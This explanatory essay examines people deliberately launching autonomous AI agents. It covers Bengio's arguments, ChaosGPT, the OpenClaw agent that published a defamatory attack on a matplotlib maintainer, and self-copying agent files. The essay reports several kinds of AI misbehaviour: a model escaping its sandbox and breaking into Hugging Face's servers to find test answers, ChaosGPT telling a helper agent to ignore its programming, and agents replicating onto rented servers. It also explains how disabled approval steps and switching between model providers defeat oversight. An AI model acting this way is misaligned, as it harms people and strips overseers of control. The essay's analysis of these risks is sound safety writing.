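# Humans deliberately launching autonomous AI as a route to rogue AI

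## What it means to launch an autonomous AI on purpose

Someone deliberately launches an autonomous AI when they start an AI agent intending it to act beyond anyone's control, or not caring whether anyone can stop it. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, pursuing a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The launcher is the person or group that starts the agent.

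Most writing about AI getting out of hand concerns accidents, in which the developers wanted to keep control and lost it. The explainer *AI escaped its sandbox* (2026) describes a typical incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing one of its models inside a sandbox, a virtual computer that isolates a program. The model got out through a previously unknown security flaw and worked its way across OpenAI's internal systems until it had internet access. Without being asked to by anyone at OpenAI, it then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because the answers to the test were likely to be there.

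A deliberate launch involves no such struggle, because the person in charge wants the agent loose or doesn't mind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give this possibility one paragraph in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to shape. They write that someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. They consider accidents the more common concern, and say it is uncertain how many people have such motives or whether those people could get a future system to act on them.

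### From model to agent

A language model on its own only turns one piece of text into another, using a large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, describes a model as something that answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls.

The harness is what turns it into an agent. This is the ordinary software around the model that gives it memory, tools and the loop. (Some engineers reserve "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the loop. The looser usage, in which the harness is everything except the model, is good enough here.) Suppose someone types: "Find the biggest files on this computer that nobody has opened for a month, and list any duplicates." Roughly this happens:

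1. The harness sends the model a text that contains the instruction and a list of available tools. One of the tools might be a terminal, the window in which a computer takes typed commands.
2. The model writes back a request in a fixed format: run this search command.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text.
4. The harness sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model, which writes the next request, say a comparison of two files.
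5. The loop goes round until the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches some limit and ends the run.

For a long run, the harness also needs somewhere to keep notes. The text passed back and forth serves as short-term memory, and the harness can store other material elsewhere and retrieve it when relevant, even weeks later.

A terminal removes most of the limits that the list of tools seems to set, because an agent can use it to run any program on the machine, install new ones from the internet, or write and run its own. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) claimed that an agent could do anything a person could do on a computer. That overstates agents' skill, but it is roughly right about what they can access.

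Someone who deliberately launches an autonomous AI can set or change its goal with a sentence in plain language, without programming. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, warned in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that almost anyone could give a malicious goal to a system that understands language, even if the system understood the goal imperfectly. The software around the model, called the harness, contains the rule for when to stop and any step at which a person approves each command, and whoever sets up the machine decides whether the agent runs in a sandbox. Anyone who controls the software around the model can leave out all of these safeguards.

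### Who can switch it off

When people use a model over the internet, the weights usually stay on the developer's servers, so each turn of the agent's loop sends a request to the developer. The developer can monitor or refuse these requests, change the model for all users at once, or close the account, which leaves the harness without a model to call. Someone who launches an agent this way therefore depends on the developer continuing to allow it.

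Open weights remove that dependence. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without further permission. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models designed for use in agents. OpenAI does not offer them through its paid API, so people run them on rented cloud machines or on hardware they manage themselves. OpenAI writes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the models further until they no longer refuse harmful requests, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or "to revoke access".

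Websites that host open-weight models can remove them, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. Early in 2026, the same report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. The decision whether to publish weights also involves benefits, both for research and for people who could never afford to train a model.

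When someone launches an agent built on open weights, the model's developer cannot switch it off, but whoever controls the machine it runs on still can. A launcher who runs the agent on a computer at home can unplug it. If the launcher rents a machine in a data centre, the data centre's owner can also shut the agent down if they find out about it. This remains true at least until the agent can copy itself to new machines and keep running there, which would make it a replicator.

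### Rogue AI and its neighbours

Here, a rogue AI is an autonomous AI that acts outside anyone's effective control and could do serious harm, however it came to do so. Bengio's definition of a "potentially rogue AI" has a higher threshold for harm, catastrophe for a large fraction of humanity, and doesn't mention control or how the system came to be that way.

In everyday speech, "going rogue" suggests disobedience. *Going rogue* (Haggstrom, 2026) discusses a science website's article, published after the OpenAI incident, whose headline denied that the models had gone "rogue". People can argue at length about whether this sense of the word fits an accident, but it doesn't fit a deliberate launch, because an agent that wrecks things on someone's instructions is obeying them. Such an agent can be just as dangerous as one that drifted away from its instructions.

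Unlike "rogue AI", which refers to a system, "loss of control" refers to a situation. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue agent on a few hijacked servers that engineers could remove within a week would not meet this definition.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to cause. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its developers or users meant it to have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the two by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent, and allows that a single case can involve both.

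In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues list three requirements for a loss of control: the AI must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and the opportunity. Deliberate launches deserve separate treatment because the launcher can provide the last two. With accidents, much of the argument is about why a system that people trained to be helpful would turn against them. A launcher can simply write that propensity into the instructions, and can also hand over passwords, an internet connection and a bank account. If the model's safety training makes it refuse, a launcher with open weights can try to train the refusals away. The launcher still needs a model that is capable of undermining human control.

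### Three kinds of launcher

Misanthropic launchers want to cause mass harm. Bengio traces this motive to anger over injustice, hatred rooted in racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults, sociopathy, and psychotic episodes. Such people have always existed, but he argues that they have done limited damage because they are fairly rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe.

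Successionist launchers think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and they start an agent to help that along. Bengio warned that some people might welcome such a replacement in a 2024 CNBC interview at the One Young World Summit in Montreal, which NBC Philadelphia (2024) also carried. Futurism's fuller version of the remark includes "it's a fringe, but these people can have a lot of power". Bengio and colleagues also mention a related group, people who have grown attached to an AI system and want to lift its restrictions for ethical reasons. This group only partly fits the successionist category, since someone may want an AI to be free without wanting it to rule.

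Reckless launchers want an autonomous agent for fun, for money or out of curiosity, and accept the danger. This group is the hardest to define, because millions of people run agents. A person counts as a launcher if they know that the agent may become impossible to stop and start it anyway, so someone who leaves a coding agent working overnight and expects to stop it in the morning does not qualify.

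Sorting people by motive has limited use because launchers can intend different things by the same act. A launcher may intend the agent to cause harm, or may intend it to be independent, so that nobody, perhaps including the launcher, can call it back. Some launchers intend only to start the agent and see what it does.

Someone who launches an autonomous AI may want the launch itself, the AI's independence, or the harm it does, without wanting all three. A misanthrope wants the harm and may find independence a nuisance, since an agent that nobody can steer might do something else, though it would also carry on after the launcher's arrest. A successionist wants the independence, and might accept the human deaths that could follow or see them as somebody else's problem. A prankster wants only to start the AI and would probably be horrified by what it did next.

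Bengio draws part of this distinction in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), when he asks experts to put probabilities on statements about a future superhuman AI. In one, someone intentionally instructs the AI to achieve something catastrophic. In another, someone instructs it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation. The second statement doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone, so it would cover both a successionist who wanted the AI to survive at all costs and a hobbyist who gave it the same instruction to see what would happen.

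### What to ask of each case

Three questions about deliberate launches are open, and the cases that follow bear on all of them.

- What category do they belong to: misuse, misalignment or something else? The answer has practical weight, because the usual remedies differ. Shah and colleagues would meet misuse mainly by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, and misalignment by training the model better and then guarding against it as if it were an untrusted insider. A launcher with open weights at home is out of reach of most of that.
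- Would they bring dangerous rogue AI sooner than accidents would? A launcher can skip the wait for something to go wrong, but may also be working with weaker models than the leading companies have.
- How much risk do they add? Launches might come early and still add little, if accidents were going to produce the same result soon afterwards or if nearly everyone who tried was incompetent.

The cases vary, and some involve no AI. Asking who set the goal, who wanted the harm, and who could stop the agent makes them easier to compare. The answers are fairly clear for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI set the goal of doing well on a test, and no person wanted the harm. The model was running on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could have stopped it as soon as anyone there noticed. If a misanthrope deliberately launched an open-weights model, that person would both set the goal and want the harm,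 and might be the only one who knew which machine to shut down.

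## Bengio's argument that a few people would be enough

Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and had long assumed that machines smarter than people were 20 to 100 years away. He lowered his estimate to between 5 and 20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the essay he tries to explain how such machines could lead to catastrophe, starting with the most direct route, in which somebody builds a rogue AI because they want to kill a great many people.

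### From brains to rogue AI

Bengio calls an AI "potentially rogue" because of what it could do, even if it has harmed nobody yet. His argument that people could build one starts from two hypotheses.

Bengio's first hypothesis is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because the brain is itself a biological machine. He argues that anyone who rejects this has to believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it can't be reduced to computations that would run just as well on other hardware. His second hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would surpass people. It could copy itself onto other machines and pool what all the copies learned, and it could read the whole internet, which no person has time to do. Bengio grants that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks, but evolution was limited to about 12 watts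 per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips draws about a million watts.

From these he derives three claims:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals of its own. They already train goal-seeking systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, so the missing ingredient is the intelligence.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
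3. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence, since nobody has to solve the safety problem first.

The claim about goals is the contentious one. Bengio imagines someone asking an AI to fix climate change, and the AI designing a virus to cut the human population because its instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm. He acknowledges that harm may follow but need not, and that researchers may learn to align such systems. He replies that they haven't yet, and that a slight mismatch in goals matters more as the AI becomes more powerful than the people around it. He also concedes that being able to build such an AI doesn't mean anyone will, and he spends the rest of the essay on why somebody might.

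Much of the dispute over alignment is irrelevant to the risk of a deliberate launch. Even if careful companies learn to build safe superintelligence, someone could still leave out the safety measures. If alignment means only that an AI does what its user wants, solving it would help a genocidal user, because the AI would carry out their instructions more reliably.

### The fastest route

Bengio thinks that once a method for building a rogue AI exists, the fastest route to one is a person with the skills and means who builds it with the explicit goal of destroying all or part of humanity. This is plausible, since the other routes require something to go wrong first. But because his claim starts from the point where the method exists, it doesn't imply that the first rogue AI will be deliberate. Companies could have serious accidents with their own models well before a misanthrope has access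 to anything comparable.

Violent people are limited by their small numbers and their lack of means, and a public recipe would remove only the second limit. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would use a superintelligent AI to kill as many people as possible. If a thousand engineers have access to it, and they are as likely as anyone else to do this, the chance that at least one of them would is about one in ten thousand. If a billion people have access, about a hundred of them would.

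Bengio contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which take huge amounts of capital and expertise to build. He adds that each bomb destroys one city or region. In his FAQ of June 2023, he writes that anybody can download AI software or send requests to a model, generally without a licence.

Two trends worried Bengio. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave well, but within months users had found "jailbreaks", wordings that got it to ignore its restrictions. Meanwhile, hardware was getting cheaper and open-source models were improving, so any hacker would soon be able to write the standing instructions for a capable model. Those instructions might be to get rich, spread disinformation or commit genocide, although Bengio says no AI in 2023 could carry out a genocide.

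The essay moves rather quickly between building a rogue AI and asking one to destroy humanity. Training a leading model needs an organisation with a great deal of money, whereas instructing one takes a sentence. The claim that a few people would be enough is therefore convincing for instructing a model but much less so for training one, and the argument relies on somebody else having trained the model and let it out of their control.

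To explain why anyone in their right mind would deliberately launch an autonomous AI that could go rogue, Bengio points in the FAQ to history's many genocides and to the many wars that killed a large share of the side that started them. Even if most people are decent, a few who aren't would be enough. He also mentions ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had told, as a joke, to destroy humanity. His better example of recklessness is from 1945, when the physicists of the Manhattan Project went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

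The essay also describes routes to rogue AI that don't involve malice. An AI might form a dangerous subgoal while pursuing a harmless or limited goal. For example, a military system told to destroy the enemy's computer networks might come to treat people as obstacles. Competition between developers might favour ever more autonomous systems, because people copy whatever works. And some researchers would love to build an artificial creature like themselves, and might give it a survival instinct. This last route is also partly a deliberate launch, because the builder chooses to include the instinct. The builder doesn't wish anyone harm, and may even feel something like a parent's affection for the result.

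### A world that also has AI

The argument is weakest where it compares a superintelligent AI with unaided human beings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarized the argument for a general audience, saying that machines could surpass human abilities, that people can turn them into agents, and that those agents could pursue goals that conflict with human values. This summary leaves out other people's AIs. By the time someone can launch a superintelligent agent, other people will presumably have them too, and most of those people will want to stay alive. As readers soon objected, a rogue AI would have to defeat both humanity and all of humanity's other AIs.

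Bengio accepts part of this in the FAQ, where he says good AIs could help to detect pathogens, secure computers and track fraud. But he argues that people would need to know how to make an AI safe before relying on it for defence, and that this would take far more research than anyone was paying for. Even then, he wouldn't trust good AIs as the only protection.

Bengio worries most about a sudden jump in capabilities, in which someone finds a better algorithm, trains it with the enormous datasets and computing power that the industry already uses, and gets a system far more intelligent than people or any existing AI. The handlers of the first such system, he writes, would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He would want a committee, rather than one person, to decide what to ask the system in its first tests. If capabilities grew slowly instead, society would have a chance to adapt.

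This answers the objection, but for a different launcher from the one in the essay. A jump of this kind needs resources on the scale of the largest AI companies, so the people able to launch the AI would probably be a company's or a government's own staff. A hate-filled loner would have to wait until the method was public, and by then its discoverers would have had time to use it to prepare. The argument needs wide access for a few people to be enough, but narrow access for the defenders to have nothing comparable. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, although they could be met if a thief took the model in its first week or a company published it before understanding what it could do.

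Faster progress doesn't rescue the argument either, at least for launchers who rely on open weights. If public models are some months behind the best private ones, then the quicker the progress, the more those months are worth to the defenders. (They do have to use the time. Owning a better AI is not the same as having repaired every hospital's computers with it.)

About a year after the FAQ, Bengio gave an answer that doesn't depend on a jump. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* responds to the claim that "good AIs" would beat "bad AIs" because there are more good people. Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, and that having more good AIs may not help if attacking is much easier than defending. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once, while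 the defenders start looking for a cure only when people are already ill. He thinks armies seldom use such weapons mainly because the disease may spread to their own side, which wouldn't worry an AI bent on eliminating humanity.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that friendly superintelligent AIs might design a candidate vaccine quickly, but that testing, manufacturing and distributing it would still take months or years. During that time the attacker could release more viruses.

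This is a much better reply, because the rogue AI only has to move first, not be cleverer than its opponents. Still, an AI without robots would need people or laboratories to make the pathogen, which gives defenders a chance to step in before the release. The FAQ itself suggests making it harder to order synthetic biology products without registering as a trusted human. If attackers do have such an advantage, people with an obedient AI could exploit it too, so the reply is as much a reason to fear AI-assisted weapons as to fear agents that nobody controls. With an uncontrolled agent, though, arresting the person who launched it might not prevent a second virus.

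### What Bengio would do about it

His remedies follow from the two limits on violent people: keep the means scarce, and make the people scarcer.

Bengio would restrict access to superhuman AI systems that nobody has shown to be safe, much as governments restrict nuclear technology, guns and planes, so that few people have the means to launch a rogue AI. Ideally, neutral international organisations would develop the most powerful systems. These organisations would resemble a cross between the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory, and would not publish the code or the weights. He admits that this would slow research and that outlaws might carry on in secret, but he expects them to have less money and fewer top scientists.

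Despite this argument, Bengio wrote in his later post that open models might be doing more good than harm to safety for now, because academics can study them. He objected to company executives, rather than elected governments, deciding when that would stop being true.

The essay also proposes a ban on giving autonomy to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The industry has instead built agents on far stronger models, and ordinary customers now use them.

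Bengio would make violent people rarer by reducing poverty, injustice and inequality, teaching compassion and critical thinking, offering mental health care everywhere, and redesigning world politics so that wars stop. There are other good reasons to do all this, but if a few people are enough, as he argues, cutting the number of would-be launchers from a hundred to fifty gives very little protection against deliberate launches. Restricting access does more, because it can keep those people from ever getting the system.

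Bengio rejects constant surveillance of everyone as a way to stop individuals from unleashing a rogue AI. He notes that some people have considered a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance, and cites Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He objects that this would destroy democracy, and he doesn't think it would work, because a government that controlled both a centralised AI and all political power would put keeping that power ahead of preventing AI catastrophes. He adds in the FAQ that a ruling clique might wrongly believe itself safe from its own AI. He does accept narrower kinds of monitoring, like the checks that governments already make on large flows of money, and would require people to register in person for internet accounts that let them act online.

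### Scientist AI, and the person who removes the guardrail

In the 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. This idea became his main research programme, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, to build what he calls Scientist AI. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, LawZero began with $30 million from donors, which he estimated would fund about 18 months of basic research.

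Bengio and colleagues describe the design in the 2025 paper on superintelligent agents. A "world model" generates possible explanations for the data and gives higher probabilities to those that are short and predict the data well. An "inference machine" then answers questions by averaging over those explanations. The number of people who have written that the Earth is flat should not sway its answer about whether that is true, because "someone wrote this" and "this is true" are separate statements with separate probabilities.

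Bengio and his co-authors want to prevent the Scientist AI from acquiring goals. They would train it on a fixed body of data, so that changing the world never improves its score, and have it answer each question with no memory of previous ones. It could also serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was too high.

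All this is aimed at accidents, and someone who wants to launch an autonomous AI can undo it by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve their goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A harness does essentially the same for any language model, and Bengio had already pointed out in the FAQ that someone could write such a wrapper around a safe AI. In the 2025 paper, he and his coauthors acknowledge that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes. They would rely on technical guardrails, security around the system, and the law to prevent this. The first two work while someone responsible is running the servers, but do little about a stolen or published copy.

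By 2025, Bengio's list of people who might launch autonomous AI had grown to include many without genocidal aims. He and his colleagues mention operators who don't understand the danger, others who decide that the profit or the damage is worth it, and successionists. They also mention well-meaning people who give an AI a drive to preserve itself because they want a more human-like companion. An AI can acquire such a drive without a bug or training failure. In his earlier post, Bengio called such a drive a possible "gift" from a small minority.

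Since neither safe design nor treaties would stop everyone, Bengio also wants defences. In comments to a US government advisory committee, he recommended classified research on countermeasures against rogue AIs, including any that people intentionally create as harmful tools. The 2025 paper adds that humanity may need a safe superintelligent *agent* to defend it against a rogue one, and that scientists could use Scientist AI to find out whether such an agent is possible. Bengio has never dismissed using AI to defend against AI, but he doesn't think anyone can count on having the defender in time.

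*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in April 2026 and published that May, gives the most recent version of his view. Bengio had become much more optimistic. After about eight months of mathematical work, he saw a path to avoiding loss of control, "at least unintended loss of control". He also believed that the same honest predictor could become a capable agent if it were asked how likely each action was to achieve the user's goal while staying safe, and actions were chosen accordingly. He now thought it more likely that a small group would use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than that people would lose control of AI.

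Bengio said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could still remove the guardrail or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", and that this would be "equally dangerous". Technical safety was therefore not enough, and he called for international agreements on managing both the risks and the power.

Readers of the interview doubted that even careful developers would behave as he hoped. Michael Dickens commented that he expected many people to skip asking a Scientist AI whether their plans were safe and just ask it how to build superintelligence. Another commenter, Linch, compared an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim with one whose AI holds the gun, and thought the second had the advantage. A launcher's unrestrained agent would have the same advantage over defenders whose AIs could only give advice. Bengio's agent version is meant to remove that handicap. In April 2026, LawZero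 planned to begin by training small models with the new method and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size.

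## ChaosGPT and other agents started as a joke or left unattended

On 5 April 2023, an anonymous user posted a YouTube video of ChaosGPT, a program they had told to destroy humanity. This is the joke that Bengio mentions in his FAQ. ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free tool for turning OpenAI's language models into agents, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards had released six days earlier.

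### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT was an early harness that ran a model in the usual loop of requests and results. The user gave the agent a name, a character and a list of goals, and the model wrote out its reasoning at every step. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent could browse the web, read and save files, run code, and exchange messages with other agents.

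Auto-GPT normally asked the user for permission before continuing, but a setting called continuous mode turned this off. Gridinsoft's *Strange Enthusiasts Asked ChaosGPT to Destroy Humanity and Establish World Domination* quotes the developer's warning that the setting was "potentially dangerous". ChaosGPT's owner switched it on anyway. The Quint reports that an on-screen notice also warned that the program might run forever or do things the user wouldn't usually authorise.

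The owner described the agent's character as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and typed in five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Then it started a helper agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper and instructed it to ignore its programming. This also failed, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. When the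 article came out, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

The refusal is only partly reassuring. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT also ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the same model refused to research weapons as a helper but went along with a plan to kill everyone when the harness prompted it to act as a villain. The refusal also barely hindered the agent, since it could look up the same things on Google.

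In a second video a few days later, the agent ranked its goals by how achievable they were and chose to manipulate people through Twitter. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* describes the agent's plan to win people over while hiding its true intentions, and a later tweet that "the masses are easily swayed", with the hashtags #Domination and #Control. By then the account had about 2,600 followers. The agent also noted that destroying humanity might take more power and resources than it had.

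ChaosGPT failed because its model was too weak to achieve its goals with the tools it had. An agent that can run code and use the internet could in principle do a lot of damage, but ChaosGPT mostly searched and tweeted. Continuous mode let it run indefinitely, but this helped little because the model could not find a good next step.

Bengio's argument depends on somebody giving a capable agent a terrible goal, and the ChaosGPT case shows that someone willing to do this can turn up quickly. The owner typed in such a goal within a week of getting the tool. The case doesn't show that the owner meant it. The owner filmed the run and put it on YouTube, where it drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to the website Know Your Meme. That looks like entertainment, since someone who really wanted to destroy humanity would have had good reason to keep quiet.

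With a more capable model, it would matter less whether the owner was joking, because the agent gets the same instructions either way. But how soon ChaosGPT appeared is poor evidence of how soon someone would launch a dangerous agent. ChaosGPT appeared so quickly partly because launching it was easy and seemed safe. The owner could presumably end the run by closing the program, and OpenAI, whose servers ran the model, could have cut off access. Many people who would start such an agent for an audience might hesitate if they thought it could succeed.

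### An unattended agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent whose goal was to fix bugs in scientific software did more harm than ChaosGPT had. It ran on OpenClaw, free agent software that the developer Peter Steinberger had released the previous November, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as mainly a set of instruction files, a connector to services such as email and chat, and a timer. The timer lets the agent start work on a schedule, without anyone typing a prompt.

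The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. Matplotlib required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code, and Shambaugh had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it.

The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work, searched the web for personal information about him, and published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the article's claims that he was insecure, felt threatened by AI, and was trying to "protect his little fiefdom". The article also presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised and continued sending code to other projects.

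Shambaugh had spotted that an AI wrote the attack and quickly published his own account, so it did him limited damage. Still, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

Some days later the agent's owner came forward anonymously and said they had run it as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Shambaugh published the owner's account. The owner had told the agent to find projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes, and blog about its work, and to set its own reminders for nearly all of this. After that, the owner mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

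The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Read literally, one line of the owner's statement means that they told the agent what to say, but they probably left out a "not". When the agent reported the angry reactions, the owner told it to be more professional. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the owner's eventual apology, which began with "if" and put "experiment" in quotation marks.

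The owner also published SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it should have strong opinions and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. It also told the agent not to be an asshole. The file contained no order to retaliate and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

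The owner may not have written all of this. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the owner said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. They had also connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up some of its attitude.

This account relies on an anonymous person who had an obvious reason to play down their part. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post that repeated the story, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. The best independent evidence is the agent's public record on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, but a person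 could have sent the agent an instruction at any point. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. Those estimates seem reasonable, though they are the judgement of one man, who was the target of the attack.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether the owner ordered the article, because either way such attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That's true for the victims, but it does affect what sort of event this was. If the owner ordered the article, it was harassment with a new tool. If not, nobody wanted the harm, and the owner contributed to it by setting up an argumentative agent and leaving it unattended.

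According to the owner, this was not a deliberate launch. The agent ran on a virtual machine that the owner could delete at any time. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the owner eventually did so. But being able to delete it made no practical difference during those six days. Shambaugh suspects that the owner was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

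Other people had a harder time stopping the agent. GitHub could have closed its account, but Shambaugh had no way to find the machine it ran on, and the owner had been switching between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Whether or not the owner intended that effect, the switching is the part of the set-up that looks least like carelessness, and someone deliberately launching a rogue AI would want to copy it.

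### Agents that copy their instruction files

An OpenClaw agent could also outlast the machine it started on. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, points out that these agents differ from one another only in a handful of text files, totaling around 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of OpenClaw, and the model can stay on its developer's servers. The agent therefore only has to copy its files to another computer and start OpenClaw there. Researchers have also tested whether models can copy their own weights, but a large model's weights can take up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much as the agent's files.

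In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her cloud account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw on it, copies its personality files across and starts the new agent. In the morning there are two BobClaws with the same personality and roughly the same goals.

Alice can delete both, but they could keep running if she stops paying attention, or if the copies run somewhere she can't reach and find their own money. Some companies offer free hosting, which would be enough for a while, and an owner may have left a credit card number the agents could use. Later the agents might earn cryptocurrency by doing odd jobs, asking for donations or running scams. As the copies edited their files, the versions that were best at surviving and spreading would become more common, even if nobody had designed them to spread.

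eggsyntax compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses: fraud, spam and wasted computing power, with little chance of a catastrophe unless the underlying models become much more capable. But the idea greatly lowers the bar for a deliberate launch. An amateur wouldn't need to own expensive hardware or steal a model's weights. They would need a rented model, some text files and a way to pay. The essay mentions a project called Automaton, whose creator, as eggsyntax tells it, thinks that releasing self-replicating agents into the wild would be really cool. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to explain why this was a bad idea, and got nowhere.

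Readers of *Personality Self-Replicators* raised several doubts. One, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, pointed out that only the best models were good enough and that these were expensive, so a replicator living on stolen cryptocurrency would have little room to grow. The same reader found the agent too passive to be a replicator, since it kept asking for permission, and thought that even someone who deliberately set up an agent to spread would fail, because the leading models weren't inclined to spread.

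The matplotlib case weakens the point about passivity. There, an agent's owner got it to work unsupervised for days by telling it to set reminders and stop asking. The agent was fixing bugs, though, which models are trained to do, and a model might well refuse an order to spread across the internet. The reader expected this protection to last only until open-weight models, from which people can remove the safety training, became as good as the leading models of March 2026. The reader guessed this would take six to nine months, which fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate that open models were less than a year behind.

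Another reader doubted that agents could get past the web's defences against bots. Almost none of the agents this reader had used could pass a common CAPTCHA, and they would have to sign up for servers and model access. The reader expected many failed attempts before any success, which would give people time to study the problem. This is a good objection to agents that start spreading by themselves, but a person launching an agent could open its first accounts for it. The agent's descendants would still have to open their own.

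eggsyntax's main reason for expecting the first wave to do little harm was that only a few companies sold access to good enough models, and those companies could refuse to serve the replicators. This is probably the strongest protection against an amateur with a rented model. It depends on the companies recognising the agents, and eggsyntax conceded in the discussion that picking them out of tens of trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day could be very hard. An agent that switched between companies, as MJ Rathbun did, would leave each with less to go on.

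In that discussion, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such replicators in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that humans start. One reader gave even odds that they would appear at all by the end of the year. The reader who had raised the bot defences thought agents were very unlikely to begin copying themselves spontaneously, but fairly likely to do so because somebody had designed them to. eggsyntax replied that this distinction mostly didn't matter, since the agents would be outside human control either way. But it does affect how soon they might appear, because a person who wants a replicator can supply the first server, the first payment and the instruction to spread.

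## Aum Shinrikyo and how often anyone wants to kill everyone

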